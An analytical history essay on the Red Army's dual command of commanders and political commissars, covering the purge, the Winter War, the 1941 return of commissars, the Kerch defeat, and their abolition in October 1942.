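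Reese doubts that the purge singled out the best officers, and points to survivors such as Zhukov, Konev and Vasilevsky who went on to command well. This is weak evidence that able officers were at no greater risk, because over 40 per cent of the generals whose fate is known escaped execution and prison, and some of them were bound to be good. His other evidence counts more strongly against a purge aimed at skill. Voroshilov, who ran the defence ministry, gave Stalin a list of some 300 officers to purge because he wanted to end a dispute with Tukhachevsky's group, which favoured tanks and aircraft over cavalry. A purge shaped by such quarrels would remove many capable modernisers even if nobody was targeting ability.

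### Half the officer corps, or an eighth

For decades historians estimated that the purge had claimed as many as 50,000 of about 100,000 officers. Using records from Russian archives, Reese puts the share at no more than 12.5 per cent. Lieutenants and captains suffered the most losses, but the proportion was much higher among colonels and above, so the lower figure is compatible with the heavy losses among generals.

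Other totals depend on what historians count. Whitewood writes that the purge affected at least 35,000 army leaders, including people discharged without arrest. Zakharov and Sonin cite 24,000 officers discharged and never reinstated, with nearly 10,000 arrested. The totals of 35,000 and 24,000 are roughly consistent, since Reese finds that nearly a third of the officers expelled from the Party and discharged had won reinstatement by mid-1940. Lieutenant Sigismund Torgovskii was one of those reinstated. The NKVD arrested him as a Polish spy because he had been born in formerly Russian Poland, but he appealed by letter and was back in the army in less than a year.

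Reese's percentage is low partly because the officer corps was growing. The army added almost 14,000 officers in 1937 and 57,000 in 1938, so the same number of victims made up a smaller share of the corps. The new officers who filled the posts had less experience than the men they replaced.

The army grew from 1.3 million people in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941. It was already short of about 10,000 officers before the purge intensified, and by the end of 1938 it was short of 73,000. New infantry divisions had created 33,000 posts that year. During 1938 and 1939 the army commissioned about 158,000 officers, nearly half of them junior lieutenants with six months' training or less. Before 1937, a young officer had typically spent four years at a military school.

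A week before the German invasion the army had about 439,000 officers, half of whom had served two years or less, and it needed 67,000 more. Even if all 24,000 permanently discharged officers had still been serving, the army would have been 43,000 short. The purge therefore explains only a minor part of the shortage of lieutenants. It explains much more of the inexperience at the top, because the army could train a platoon commander in six months but not a corps commander.

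### Who watched the overseers

Political officers suffered as badly as the men they supervised. Yan Gamarnik, who headed the Political Administration, shot himself on 31 May 1937, soon after his deputy, Anton Bulin, brought him the order for his dismissal. The NKVD arrested Bulin that November, and he was shot in 1938. Pyotr Smirnov succeeded Gamarnik and later headed the navy. The NKVD arrested him in the summer of 1938, and he was shot in February 1939.

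Reese finds that in 1937 and 1938 the army discharged 1,336 colonels and generals and 1,385 political officers of equivalent rank. The NKVD arrested 800 of the colonels and generals and 465 of the political officers, so a discharged political officer was less likely to be arrested. Among those of general rank, however, Zakharov and Sonin find that political officers were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to be victims than regular commanders with similar backgrounds. The two groups faced the same risk at first, but the political officers' risk rose towards the end. Zakharov and Sonin suggest that Stalin needed the political officers' cooperation early on but not later.

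A commissar had no special protection, partly because he could lose his post either by arrest or by expulsion from the Party. The Special Sections orchestrated two-thirds of the more than 9,500 arrests, and the defence ministry ordered the rest. *The Red Army and the Great Purges* (2009) describes how Party cells expelled thousands of members for associating with "enemies of the people", after which the army discharged them. These cells, which were supposed to support the commissar, often acted on local denunciations, beyond Moscow's control.

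Many people denounced others in good faith. Reese cites Captain Boris Starinov, who remembered believing that Tukhachevsky and his "gang of wreckers" were guilty. Soldiers who believed this about a marshal could easily believe it about their own commander, or about the commissar who had vouched for his orders.

The purges also reached people who might have restrained the arrests. A military procurator, a legal officer, had to approve each arrest, but the NKVD often pressured procurators to approve and sometimes got their approval only afterward. The head procurators of the Leningrad and Siberian districts were themselves purged after refusing to comply. The NKVD then lost most of its own leaders, including its chief, Nikolai Yezhov, whom Stalin replaced in 1938 and later had shot.

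All this weakened the deterrent that supervision was supposed to provide. The simplified version of Feaver's game assumed that officers who work go unpunished. If an officer who works has a chance f of punishment anyway, the condition for working becomes:

(d × q − f) × P > S

In the earlier example, an officer gains 4 by shirking, the punishment is 10, and a shirker has a 60 per cent chance of being caught and punished. If f, the chance that an officer who works is punished anyway, is zero, shirking adds 6 to his expected punishment. That is more than he gains, so he works. If f is 30 per cent, shirking adds only 3, and he does better by shirking. The numbers are only illustrative, but officers in 1937 did face arrest for their ancestry or for an old posting to Germany, which they could not change by serving well. The NKVD could also treat any operational error as sabotage, which gave commanders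 good reason to avoid decisions that might go wrong.

### Three changes at once

It is hard to say how much damage dual command did in these years, because the purge and the expansion happened at the same time. By 1939 a division might have a newly promoted commander, lieutenants with six months' training, and a commissar whose approval the commander needed. If the division moved slowly, the cause could be any of the three, or the habits Tukhachevsky had complained about in 1926.

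Comparing divisions is one way to separate the effects of the purges from those of the commissar system. In the seven divisions of the Transcaucasian district, the share of officers purged ranged from 14 to 26.5 per cent, but all seven had the same rules on commissars, so those rules could not be the reason one division later fought worse than another.

Zakharov and Sonin leave the purge's effect on commanders' decision-making to future research and warn that this effect will be difficult to isolate. For example, officers who survived the purge may have been less likely to receive front-line commands at the start of the war, in which case the records of the fighting would contain little about them.

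## How far did dual command cause the failures of the Winter War?

The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, two and a half years after putting commissars back beside its commanders. Leningrad lay 20 miles from the Finnish border, and Stalin wanted to move the border back along the Karelian Isthmus, between the Gulf of Finland and Lake Ladoga. Finland refused to give up the land. The war ended on 13 March 1940 with a Soviet victory, but the Red Army had spent the first month losing to a much weaker opponent. Dual command is one of several possible reasons for those early defeats.

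According to *The Winter War (1939-1940)* (Quist, 2020), Stalin and his senior leaders planned for Finland to collapse within 12 days and ignored subordinates who expected the campaign to take months. Four armies crossed the border. The 7th attacked on the Karelian Isthmus, where the Finns had built a belt of bunkers and obstacles called the Mannerheim Line. The 8th was to go around the north of Lake Ladoga and attack the line from behind. The 9th was to cut Finland in two at its narrowest part, and the 14th was to take the Arctic port of Petsamo.

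The Russian historian Шульц (2025), in *Зимняя война* ("The Winter War"), puts the Soviet force at about 425,000 men at the start, against about 300,000 Finns. By February the Soviets had 960,000 men and the Finns 340,000, so the Soviet advantage had grown from about 1.4:1 to about 2.8:1. The Soviets also had an overwhelming advantage in tanks and aircraft from the first day.

Nobody knows exactly how many Soviet soldiers died. Wartime unit reports add up to about 85,000 dead and missing, while lists of names compiled in 1949–51 give 126,875. Most historians now use the higher figure. Шульц prefers the lower one, because lists drawn up ten years later may include men lost in the war with Germany. The wartime reports were also poor. Boris Shaposhnikov, the Chief of the General Staff, complained that company commanders who didn't know where their men had gone would wait for replacements to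 cover the gap. Finland lost 22,000 to 26,000 dead, so even by the lower figure, more than three Soviet soldiers died for every Finn.

### The 44th Division on the Raate road

The 9th Army's 163rd Rifle Division took the village of Suomussalmi on 7 December, and the Finns then cut it off. The 9th Army sent the 44th Rifle Division to relieve it along a single forest road that crosses the border near Raate. The 44th had at least 14,000 men by the lowest estimate, against some 6,000 Finns. Deep snow kept the Soviet guns and carts on the road. Finnish ski troops struck the column from the flanks, blocked the road in several places with felled trees and attacked each section separately.

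According to The Generals of WWII's *Vinogradov, Aleksei Ivanovich*, Aleksei Vinogradov led a regiment until February 1938 and took command of the 44th Division in January 1939. His commissar was Mizin. On 22 December the Stavka, the wartime high command in Moscow, ordered the army to protect its roads with blockhouses, but the 44th built only two along 27 kilometres of road. A Finnish raid on 23–24 December killed 23 of its men and 189 horses.

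By early January the Finns had blocked the road 23 kilometres from the border, cutting off most of the division. At 1 a.m. on 5 January, Vasily Chuikov, the commander of the 9th Army, ordered Vinogradov to attack the block at 8 a.m. with at least two battalions, while an NKVD regiment attacked it from the border side. The road stayed closed. At 11 p.m. the army's Military Council told Vinogradov to bring out his equipment and fight his way to the nineteenth kilometre, which Soviet troops still held.

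On the afternoon of 6 January Vinogradov instead ordered his men to wreck the equipment. Chuikov reported that Vinogradov then left the breakout to one of his regimental commanders, took a company as escort and reached the border with 30 men by a track to the north. Late that evening, Shaposhnikov passed on the Stavka's demand that the division defend itself to the last man and not leave the Finns a single machine gun. The division left the Finns 79 guns, 37 tanks and about 280 machine guns. Forty per cent of the men who got back had no rifle. Soviet records list 4,674 casualties in the January fighting, while Finnish estimates put the Soviet dead alone at 7,000 to 9,000.

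Mizin's part is the hardest to establish. Chuikov placed him with the NKVD regiment, on the border side of the roadblock, while Vinogradov was with the regiments beyond it. If that is right, Vinogradov could not have got his commissar's signature when he gave the most important order of the battle. In his reports, Chuikov attributed no decision to Mizin and mentioned no order that he delayed. The political officer who came out with Vinogradov was Pakhomenko, the head of the division's political department.

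Lev Mekhlis, who now held Gamarnik's old post as head of the Political Administration, had come to the 9th Army. On 10 January he wrote to Stalin that he wanted to arrest Vinogradov as a coward who had destroyed his division. Early the next morning, before the trial, Mekhlis and Chuikov informed Moscow that they would carry out the sentence on the spot. The court sat for fifty minutes in the open air in front of the division. A platoon then shot Vinogradov, Pakhomenko and the chief of staff, Volkov. The Soviet authorities rehabilitated Vinogradov in November 1990.

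Mekhlis punished political officers as well as commanders. He and Chuikov had Sharov, the commander of the 662nd Regiment, and Podkhomutov, its commissar, shot in front of their men, and they would have tried Mizin if he had returned. Cherevko, a commissar with the NKVD regiment, was also executed. His commander, who was frostbitten, had been begging his escort to shoot him. When the party thought it had run into an ambush, Cherevko shot him, wounded another officer and then shot himself in the head. Cherevko survived, and a firing squad executed him on 12 January. When the chief military procurator forbade further trials of this kind, Mekhlis demanded that he withdraw the ban and insisted that he himself was not allowing "mass repressions".

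### Where the delays came from

The reports on the 44th Division attribute its serious delays to bad staff work. While Vinogradov was forward with his regiments, Volkov's headquarters passed on the army's orders late or not at all. Volkov also reported that his men had cleared the block at the twenty-third kilometre when they had not, and sent supply carts up to it, which made the jam worse. The division sent its messages in a compromised code because the army's former chief of staff had not warned Chuikov about it. The other delays in the table come from elsewhere on the front.

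| What came late | Recorded cause |
|---|---|
| Army orders to Vinogradov, early January | Divisional staff did not forward them |
| Fire from the howitzer regiment at the border, idle for a day | No order to fire until Chuikov intervened |
| Reinforcements by sea from Archangel, 2–7 January | Too few icebreakers and heavy cranes |
| The 8th Army's general offensive, planned for 19 January | The Stavka thought one division had not yet recovered |
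| A 13th Army raid, 19 February | Orders passed down late; an officer who could not navigate by compass |

None of these records mentions an order that waited for a commissar's assent, but such delays could have gone unrecorded. Mekhlis, who wrote or co-signed most of the reports on the 44th, ran the commissars and so had little reason to look for faults in the system. An order with two signatures also carries only one time of issue, so one that a commander and his commissar argued over for two hours would look the same as one they agreed on in a minute.

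Commanders and commissars were sometimes punished together. The raiding force in the table got lost, came under fire and had 94 men killed or wounded. The 13th Army's Military Council removed both the commander, Captain Egorov, and his commissar, Pavlov, partly because they had let each company find its own way. Chuikov's council had earlier reprimanded a corps commander and his commissar for blowing up ammunition instead of bringing all of it out. If both men are punished for a decision that goes wrong, both have a reason to delay it or ask for orders, but nothing in these cases shows that any of them did so.

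The clearest interference in the commanders' work came from Moscow. On 1 January the Stavka forbade regiments to send more than one or two platoons to scout the Finnish front line. In February it rejected Chuikov's plan for ski brigades, then made all the northern armies split their ski battalions into squadrons of 150 men and listed the tasks these could be given. Some of this was sensible, since commanders had been sending ski troops without artillery against fortified positions. The Stavka did not ignore its generals altogether. When the commander of the 8th Army criticised two-regiment divisions, it told him he was wrong and scolded him for not simply asking for more infantry, but it sent him the third regiments anyway. Still, it was deciding matters that a divisional commander might expect to settle himself, and dropping the requirement for a commissar's signature would not have changed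 that.

### What the officers told Stalin

From 14 to 17 April 1940 Stalin and the army's leaders met commanders and commissars in the Kremlin to review the war, and a verbatim record of the meeting survives. Stalin complained mainly of overconfidence, telling the officers that the occupation of eastern Poland the previous September had been a "military stroll" and had spoiled the army. In a December directive, Voroshilov, Stalin and Shaposhnikov (1939) had already ordered commanders to explain to their troops, before sending them to the front, that the war in Finland was "a serious war", quite unlike the Polish campaign.

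Shaposhnikov admitted that the Red Army had spent too little time preparing. It had only fragmentary intelligence on the concrete fortifications, and it had expected the Finns to field up to ten infantry divisions and some fifteen separate battalions. The Red Army began with 21 divisions, which gave it no decisive superiority, and ended with 58.

The commanders and the commissars gave much the same account of what went wrong. Tank Archives' *Winter War Tank Discussion, Part 1* (2015) translates parts of three speeches. Semenov, the commissar of the 50th Corps, recalled that in war games his side had reached Vyborg, the main city behind the Mannerheim Line, "in no time at all, with a break for lunch". In the war itself, two infantry divisions, part of a third and five tank brigades jammed together on one narrow road, and it took several days to untangle them. Pshennikov, who commanded the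 142nd Division, said that a tank brigade blocked the only road to one of his regiments, so its supplies had to be carried forward on foot.

Sinitsin, the commissar of the front's armoured forces, said he had never seen tanks and infantry cooperate properly in training. He said many political workers had "a very low level of military knowledge", and described three or four men, led by a political officer, taking one lightly wounded soldier to the rear and staying there. He wanted political workers and commanders to be better trained, but did not propose taking away the political workers' powers.

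These excerpts mostly concern tanks, so it proves little that they don't mention the second signature. Few officers would have wanted to tell Stalin that a system he had restored three years earlier was losing battles. But Sinitsin did criticise political workers in front of Stalin, so the subject was not completely off limits. His criticism is the best evidence from the meeting that unqualified overseers were a problem. He did not claim, however, that these men had blocked or changed orders out of ignorance, so his criticism does not support a charge of interference.

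### Snow, training and the missing generals

Several other explanations for the December defeats have been proposed, and most have better evidence than dual command. According to Gady's *Breaking the Mannerheim Line* (2023), the winter was the second coldest in Finland since 1828. On the evening of 9 January the 9th Army's hospitals held 671 frostbitten men from the 44th Division and only 98 wounded. The division had left most of its wounded behind, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the cold, but 671 is still a large number of frostbite cases.

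Two days before the invasion, the 163rd Division had no skis. On 3 January the defence ministry's representative with the 9th Army reported that the troops were afraid of the forest, did not ski and were exceptionally poorly trained for winter and night fighting. A week later, another senior officer inspecting the 8th Army found about half of the artillery idle because nobody could see targets for it. A company that went into the forest had no sledges to carry food and ammunition, so it had to return to its field kitchen after a day or two, however quickly a commissar signed its orders.

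Stalin also blamed the officers who had written the army's doctrine, many of whom he had killed. Their field regulations of 1936 called for fast attacks by tanks, infantry and aircraft deep into the enemy's rear. In *The Soviet-Finnish War, 1939-1940*, Bozek, a US Army major, concludes that the doctrine was not the main cause of the failure, because the army was too badly trained to carry it out. The army's large exercises in the 1930s had been closer to rehearsed parades than to tactical training. Bozek does fault the doctrine for not fitting what Stalin wanted from the army in 1939.

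The best support for Bozek's view comes from the border between Mongolia and Manchuria, where in 1939 Georgy Zhukov surrounded and destroyed a Japanese force with much the same methods. Commissars served beside commanders in his army too, so the victory shows that an army under dual command could manoeuvre quickly when its troops were prepared and the ground suited them. At the April meeting, however, Stalin dismissed such fighting as a minor episode. An army also needs far more competent officers to invade a country than to win one battle.

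The purge had removed many of those officers. Bozek argues that it suppressed original thought and badly damaged the army's leadership. Vinogradov's rise from commanding a regiment to commanding a division in about a year is consistent with this, though one man's career cannot show how much the purge mattered. On 12 January the Stavka dismissed two army commanders, two army chiefs of staff and a corps commander, but named no commissar in the order. It accused the corps commander of lacking initiative and the chiefs of staff of not knowing the true state of their own units. Either inexperience or fear of reporting bad news would explain these failings.

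### The February breakthrough

What happened next is the hardest test of the claim that dual command caused the failures. In January the Red Army stopped its main attack on the Isthmus, and the Stavka put Semyon Timoshenko in charge of a new North-Western Front there. According to Gady, Timoshenko spent most of the month preparing. He gave every assault formation a forward artillery observer with a radio, and the 123rd Division rehearsed its attack three times on a life-size copy of the Finnish defences. The tanks were to stay with the infantry and artillery and widen any gap they made, instead of racing ahead.

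The bombardment began on 1 February and lasted ten days, and in one 24-hour period Soviet guns fired more than 300,000 shells. The 123rd Division attacked on 11 February. Within two hours, tanks had blocked the firing slits of the bunker the Finns called Poppius, and one of the division's regiments had captured it. Two days later Soviet troops broke through a second line of defences. By the end of the month the Finnish government had decided to negotiate.

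The army did this under the same statute on commissars as in December. Gady writes that the high command abolished the commissar's power to overrule commanders in the January reorganisation, but the statute that gave commissars their powers remained in force until August, seven months later. On 24 February the 13th Army's council was still removing Pavlov as a commissar and asking for a replacement. Even so, some commissars may have interfered less after January. Gady's account also conflicts with the order that created the front: Gady names Zhukov as Timoshenko's chief of staff, whereas the order names Smorodinov.

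Commanders could also show initiative under this system. Kryukov, a colonel who took over the 306th Rifle Regiment, told the April meeting that he spent 11 days training small assault teams under young officers. On 21 February he took 70 casualties, 18 of them dead, in a daytime attack on a group of pillboxes. He asked permission to try again at night, and his corps commander made it an order. The teams crawled forward in a snowstorm, climbed on top of the pillboxes and blew them up. The only casualty was a commissar who stood too close to the explosion and went deaf for three days. A few nights later Kryukov took over a battalion from a neighbouring division and counterattacked, which he said was against the regulations. Voroshilov was in the audience, so Kryukov may have polished his success story, but nobody appears to have punished him for acting on his own judgement.

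Dual command was in force in both December and February, so it cannot by itself explain why the Red Army did so much better in February. The February success also rules out the strongest claim against commissars, that their presence made the army unable to plan, prepare and carry out a large attack. The same reasoning applies to the purge, because the army lacked the executed generals in both months. Between December and February, the army changed its troop and gun numbers, training, supplies, plan and several senior commanders, and these changes probably account for most of the improvement.

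The February success doesn't rule out that dual command did real harm, since a second signature matters much less in a rehearsed attack than in an ambush on a forest road. The February fighting in the north was more like the ambush, and it went much worse. On 3 February, while artillery was shelling the Mannerheim Line, Chuikov was sending a ski brigade to help the 54th Division, parts of which the Finns had surrounded. Dual command may have made such fights harder to win, but the Soviet troops there also lacked the skis, training and local knowledge that the Finns had.

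An army that outnumbers its enemy by nearly three to one can win despite a serious fault, but lose more men because of it. The statute covered the whole army, so there are no Soviet divisions without commissars to compare with the rest. I think dual command was at most a secondary cause of the December defeats. The 44th Division would probably have lost its guns under a sole commander too, because it was strung out along one road with two blockhouses and no protected flank, and its staff reported obstacles cleared when they were not.

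### The decree of August 1940

On 12 August 1940, five months after the war ended, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet abolished the 1937 statute that had made commissars equal to commanders. In the decree's opening lines, as reproduced by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, the Presidium said that the institution of commissars had "already fulfilled its basic tasks" and that the commanding officers had "in recent years gained greatly in strength". It also wanted to increase the commander's authority.

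The official explanation for withdrawing the commissars did not mention Finland, though the timing suggests that the war influenced the decision. The government said that supervision had succeeded and that commanders no longer needed it, much as Trotsky had predicted in 1919. This was an odd claim, because the government had shot more than 40 per cent of its generals in those same years. But it let Stalin withdraw the commissars without admitting that bringing them back had been a mistake.

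The decree put a deputy commander for political affairs into corps, divisions, brigades and smaller units, and also into fleets and military schools. It left the Military Councils of the districts, army groups and armies in place. Political members still sat on the councils that ran the armies, and the Presidium now required those councils to supervise daily the political work in the corps, divisions and brigades below them.

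## Why did dual command return in 1941 and end in 1942?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, ten months after the Soviet government had declared its commanders strong enough to lead alone. By mid-July German troops had taken Minsk and were entering Smolensk, on the main road to Moscow. On 16 July the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet brought the commissars back.

### What the commissar answered for in 1941

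The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) gives the official reasons for the return of dual command and does not mention the Red Army's retreat. According to the Presidium, the war had widened political work and complicated the work of regimental and divisional commanders, so political workers had to stop confining themselves to propaganda and take responsibility for military work at the front, as they had in the Civil War. The Presidium put commissars into every regiment, division, staff and military school, in the rear as well as at the front, and political instructors into companies, batteries and squadrons.

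An order that the Presidium ratified the same day made the commissar fully responsible, equally with the commander, for the unit's military tasks and for its readiness to fight "to the last drop of blood". He had to help any commander who did his duty honourably and strengthen that commander's authority. He also had to keep "rigid control" over the fulfilment of the high command's orders.

The commissar's job in 1941 was wider than the one Trotsky had described in April 1918, when the commander alone answered for the military result. The commissar now watched whether the commander obeyed orders from above, whereas Trotsky's commissar had watched for treason in the commander's own orders. While whole armies were falling back, the government probably worried less about plots than about officers who retreated without permission.

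The English version of the order, which an American journal printed that autumn, has four short articles and does not mention a second signature. But a commissar who would answer for a failed attack had good reason to want a say in it beforehand. TIME magazine reported in October 1942, when the system ended, that officers no longer had to consult a political collaborator before making a decision, which implies that they had been required to until then.

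The government held commanders and commissars equally responsible in practice. On 3 November 1941, during the battle for Moscow, Zhukov ordered the commander and commissar of the 133rd Rifle Division executed in front of their troops for breaking his orders on the defence of the town of Ruza (Kudryashov, *On the way to Stalingrad*, 2023).

Commissars may not have been able to do much about the defeats of 1941. Kudryashov writes that Soviet troops that summer and autumn had to attack and counterattack without proper reconnaissance or enough artillery and air support, and often without enough men. Commissars could perhaps keep frightened soldiers in their trenches, but they could not supply more artillery.

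A commissar might even make a defeat worse. Beshanov, in *Год 1942 — «учебный»* ("1942, the 'Training' Year"), argues that a rigid defence, with commanders forbidden to give ground, led to the huge encirclements of 1941. Beshanov is a polemical popular historian who puts nearly everything in the worst light, but his explanation is plausible. If a division has only hours to retreat before it is surrounded, a commissar who strictly enforces an old order to hold may prevent its escape.

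The commissars were not to blame for all of the defeats of 1941, since the army lost Minsk under one-man command, before they returned. It won its first large victory of the war, the counter-offensive outside Moscow in December 1941, under dual command. By Beshanov's figures, the fighting that winter pushed the Germans back 150 to 300 kilometres. As in Finland, the army both lost badly and won under the same command system.

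### Kozlov and Mekhlis in the Crimea

The most notorious case of divided authority in this period was on the Crimean Front, a group of three armies under General Dmitry Kozlov on the Kerch peninsula, at the eastern end of the Crimea. According to *Active Defense, South*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the war in the east, Kozlov attacked in waves from late February into April but never broke out of the isthmus that joins the peninsula to the rest of the Crimea.

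Lev Mekhlis was there with him. *Work with Fighters of Non-Russian Nationality Was Underestimated* (Bezugolny, 2025) dates Mekhlis's arrival to 20 January 1942, while *Active Defense, South* puts it in March. He came as the representative of the Stavka, not as the front's commissar, and remained head of the Main Political Directorate, as the old Political Administration was now called. He was also a deputy defence minister and wrote to Stalin directly, so he had far more power over the commander than any regimental commissar had over his.

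Bezugolny reports that in February 35 per cent of the front's soldiers came from the Caucasus, and many conscripts from there knew little Russian. Mekhlis repeatedly asked Stalin to replace them with Russians. When that failed, he regrouped them into a Georgian, an Armenian and an Azerbaijani division, brought in about 70 Party and government officials as political officers for each, and had newspapers printed in their languages. He lobbied in Moscow for the front's candidates to command these divisions. He also wanted the law on traitors translated, because he thought soldiers most needed to know that the state would punish their families. Some of this was useful and needed, since many soldiers knew little Russian. But in doing it Mekhlis was helping to run the front, which was Kozlov's job.

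Kozlov also answered to his front's Military Council, which had its own chief political officer. On 21 April the Stavka added a regional headquarters under Marshal Semyon Budyonny, which took command of the Crimean Front, the Sevastopol garrison, and the naval and air forces in the area. With so many people sharing authority, several of them could claim that someone else was responsible for a failure.

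The German commander, Erich von Manstein, had far fewer troops, with six German and three Romanian divisions available to attack. Alexander Vasilevsky, then deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, later put the Crimean Front at 21 rifle divisions, with 347 tanks to Manstein's 180 and 3,577 guns and mortars to his 2,472. Manstein told his superiors on 2 April that the gap was too wide. Hitler narrowed it by sending him an air corps, which normally supported a whole army group.

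On 20 March a German tank division had attacked at the northern end of the line, lost 32 tanks and withdrawn. The Crimean Front responded by moving more troops north. Manstein therefore planned to make his main attack in the far south, where the defence was thinner, and then turn north to trap the troops there.

Soviet soldiers expected the attack on 8 May and had put up placards to tell the Germans so. But German aircraft flew more than 2,000 sorties on the first day, and by nightfall the infantry had advanced six miles. By 12 May the Soviet commanders had lost control of the battle. The town of Kerch fell within days, and Manstein declared the operation over on 19 May.

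The Germans counted 170,000 prisoners. A Soviet account gives 176,000 men lost and 120,000 evacuated, which add up to roughly the front's strength of just under 300,000. Kudryashov's figure of 265,000 prisoners is hard to reconcile with an evacuation of that size.

### Who lost Kerch

The Soviet accounts all blame Kozlov and Mekhlis but disagree about what they did wrong. Vasilevsky wrote that in late April the Stavka told them to stop preparing an offensive, build a defence in depth and expect the main attack on their left, in the south. If so, they ignored a correct warning. But according to one Soviet official history, the front was ready to launch its own attack on the day the Germans struck. General Sergei Shtemenko, who handled the Crimea for the General Staff, also recalled that its troops had deployed for an offensive in the north.

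Vasilevsky had an interest in clearing the Stavka of blame, as it had been planning that offensive for months. An army that has massed its troops forward for an attack cannot quickly rearrange them into a deep defence, and even by Vasilevsky's account Kozlov and Mekhlis had less than a month.

Divided authority seems to have done the most damage during the retreat. On the morning of 10 May the Stavka ordered the front back to the Turkish Wall, a line of ancient fortifications 18 miles west of Kerch. Vasilevsky wrote that the front command waited 48 hours before carrying out the order, then organised the withdrawal badly. The delay mattered because the main German infantry came within sight of the wall only on 12 May and crossed it early the next morning.

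Still, German tanks had almost surrounded the troops in the north by dark on 10 May, and a small motorised brigade of Germans and Romanians had already crossed the wall. An immediate retreat would have saved only part of the army. *Active Defense, South* also notes that Soviet troops had manned one of the intermediate lines on 9 May, so the front command may have reacted better than Vasilevsky acknowledged.

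The need for two people to agree before moving three armies might well have caused the two-day delay, but so could confusion, mud, air attack and fear of ordering a retreat. *Active Defense, South* does not describe Mekhlis blocking any order that Kozlov wanted to give during the battle. The evidence is clearer that both men could avoid taking responsibility for the result. During the battle, Mekhlis complained to Stalin about Kozlov. Stalin replied that Mekhlis was behaving like an outside observer, although as the Stavka's representative he was responsible for whatever happened at the front.

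Stalin dismissed and demoted Kozlov and Mekhlis, along with Kozlov's chief of staff, the front's chief political officer and two of the three army commanders. Mekhlis lost his posts in Moscow on 4 June and was reduced to the rank of corps commissar. In January 1940 he had insisted on shooting Vinogradov for losing a division, but he was not executed himself for helping to lose most of three armies.

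The Stavka's criticism went beyond the relationship between two men. After the defeats of that spring, according to Kudryashov, Stalin accused his commanders and chiefs of staff of inaction, indiscipline, poor coordination, bureaucratic leadership and a failure to understand modern war. Kudryashov thinks many of these charges were fair, but he also asks why Stalin, with all his powers, did not step in during the crises, and puts much of the blame on him.

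At Kharkov, where the Red Army attacked on 12 May, Marshal Timoshenko commanded and Nikita Khrushchev was the political member of his Military Council. In March the two had gone to Moscow together to argue for an offensive much larger than Stalin would approve. The Germans surrounded the attacking armies, and by 28 May resistance had ended. Kudryashov gives official losses of more than 270,000. The result was as bad as at Kerch, although here the commander and his political overseer had agreed on the plan. Khrushchev was not much of a check on the plan because he had become an enthusiast for it himself.

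In a message of 27 May, held by the National Security Archive, Moscow refused to send Timoshenko and Khrushchev fresh divisions. It called the new divisions untrained and told the two men to learn to fight with less bloodshed, as the Germans did. Poor command was a general problem that spring, and one overbearing representative in the Crimea cannot explain all of it.

### The five clauses of October 1942

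On 9 October 1942 the government abolished the commissars for the last time. In the preamble to *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet admitted that the system had grown out of "a certain distrust" of the old officers, some of whom had not believed that Soviet power would last. Since then, it said, the army had trained new commanders, who had been tested in the war and had proved their devotion. It added that many commissars had learned enough about fighting to take command themselves.

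This history left out the return of commissars in 1937 and 1941. By then former tsarist officers were a small minority, so distrust of them cannot have been the reason for the commissar system that the Presidium was now abolishing.

The preamble also contains the nearest thing to an official admission that dual command hurt the army. The Presidium wrote that keeping commissars "can become a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops" and put the commissars themselves in "a false position". It warned only of future harm and admitted none at Kerch or in the retreats of 1941. It did not explain the "false position", but perhaps it meant that a commissar answered for battles that everyone knew the commander was supposed to direct.

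The decree had five clauses:

1. Commanders alone command, and they answer for all military and political life in their units.
2. The government abolishes commissars in formations, units, staffs, schools and the defence ministry's own departments, and political instructors in smaller units.
3. Deputy commanders for political affairs take their places.
4. The army transfers more of the best-prepared commissars and political workers to command posts.
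5. Political workers receive the same ranks and insignia as other officers.

Clauses 1 to 3 largely repeated the reform of August 1940. The last two clauses went further by starting to turn a separate corps of political overseers into a source of ordinary officers.

### Why October 1942?

The government officially explained the end of dual command in 1942 as a sign of trust in its officers, and foreign observers accepted this. TIME read the decree as a sign that Stalin was confident of his officers' political loyalty. In sixteen months of war, the government had indeed learned a great deal about its officers that it could not have known in 1937. An officer who had fought his way out of an encirclement to rejoin the army had shown his loyalty more convincingly than any assessment in his file could. Under Feaver's theory, the government now had less reason to accept the drawbacks of close supervision.

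But the Presidium had made much the same claim in August 1940, and it reversed itself eleven months later when the army began to retreat. In the summer of 1942 the army was retreating again. On 28 July Stalin issued Order No. 227, known as "Not a Step Back", which set up penal battalions and demanded that panic-mongers be shot on the spot. Kudryashov writes that Stalin at the time saw the army chiefly as full of cowards, panic-mongers and traitors. He is unlikely to have come to trust it completely within ten weeks.

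The two measures fit together better if Stalin had come to see disloyal commanders and fleeing troops as separate problems, which earlier decrees had treated as one. He might have stopped expecting his commanders to join the enemy or plot against him, while still expecting exhausted troops to run. A commissar's signature gave some protection against a treacherous commander but did nothing to stop a company from fleeing at night. Stalin kept the harsher methods he used to prevent flight.

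Commanders' complaints are another common explanation, but they can explain the change in October 1942 only if Stalin had started listening to them. Professional officers had resented commissars since 1918, and the government had still restored them twice. Beshanov quotes a Czechoslovak military attaché, Colonel Dastich, who studied the commissar system restored in 1937 and concluded, as Soviet commanders already knew, that it could only mean divided command.

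In the autumn of 1942 the Stavka allowed front commanders to shift the boundaries between their armies and change the direction of an army's attack in the middle of an operation. Until then commanders had treated these boundaries as fixed. Beshanov takes the permission as proof of how little freedom commanders had, and adds that it applied only to those in charge of whole fronts. The concession was small, but like the October decree that ended dual command, it gave commanders more authority.

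Kerch probably helped end dual command, mainly because it led to Mekhlis's removal from the Political Directorate. If Stalin had simply concluded from Kerch that a general and a political overseer should not share command of a front, he would have reformed the fronts, but the October decree changed divisions, regiments and companies and left front command alone. Alexander Shcherbakov, who succeeded Mekhlis on 12 June, was a Party official with no military background who already oversaw propaganda and the press. He presumably had less of a stake in commissars' power over operations. The link between his appointment and the October decree is an inference from the sequence of events, since neither decree mentions either man.

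The most practical explanation is that the army needed officers. By Kudryashov's count, the Red Army lost more than two million men killed, missing or captured in the failed offensives of 1942, close to 40 per cent of its fighting strength that spring. TIME expected the decree to supply thousands of officers to replace those killed over the summer. This would explain the decree's last two clauses and its timing.

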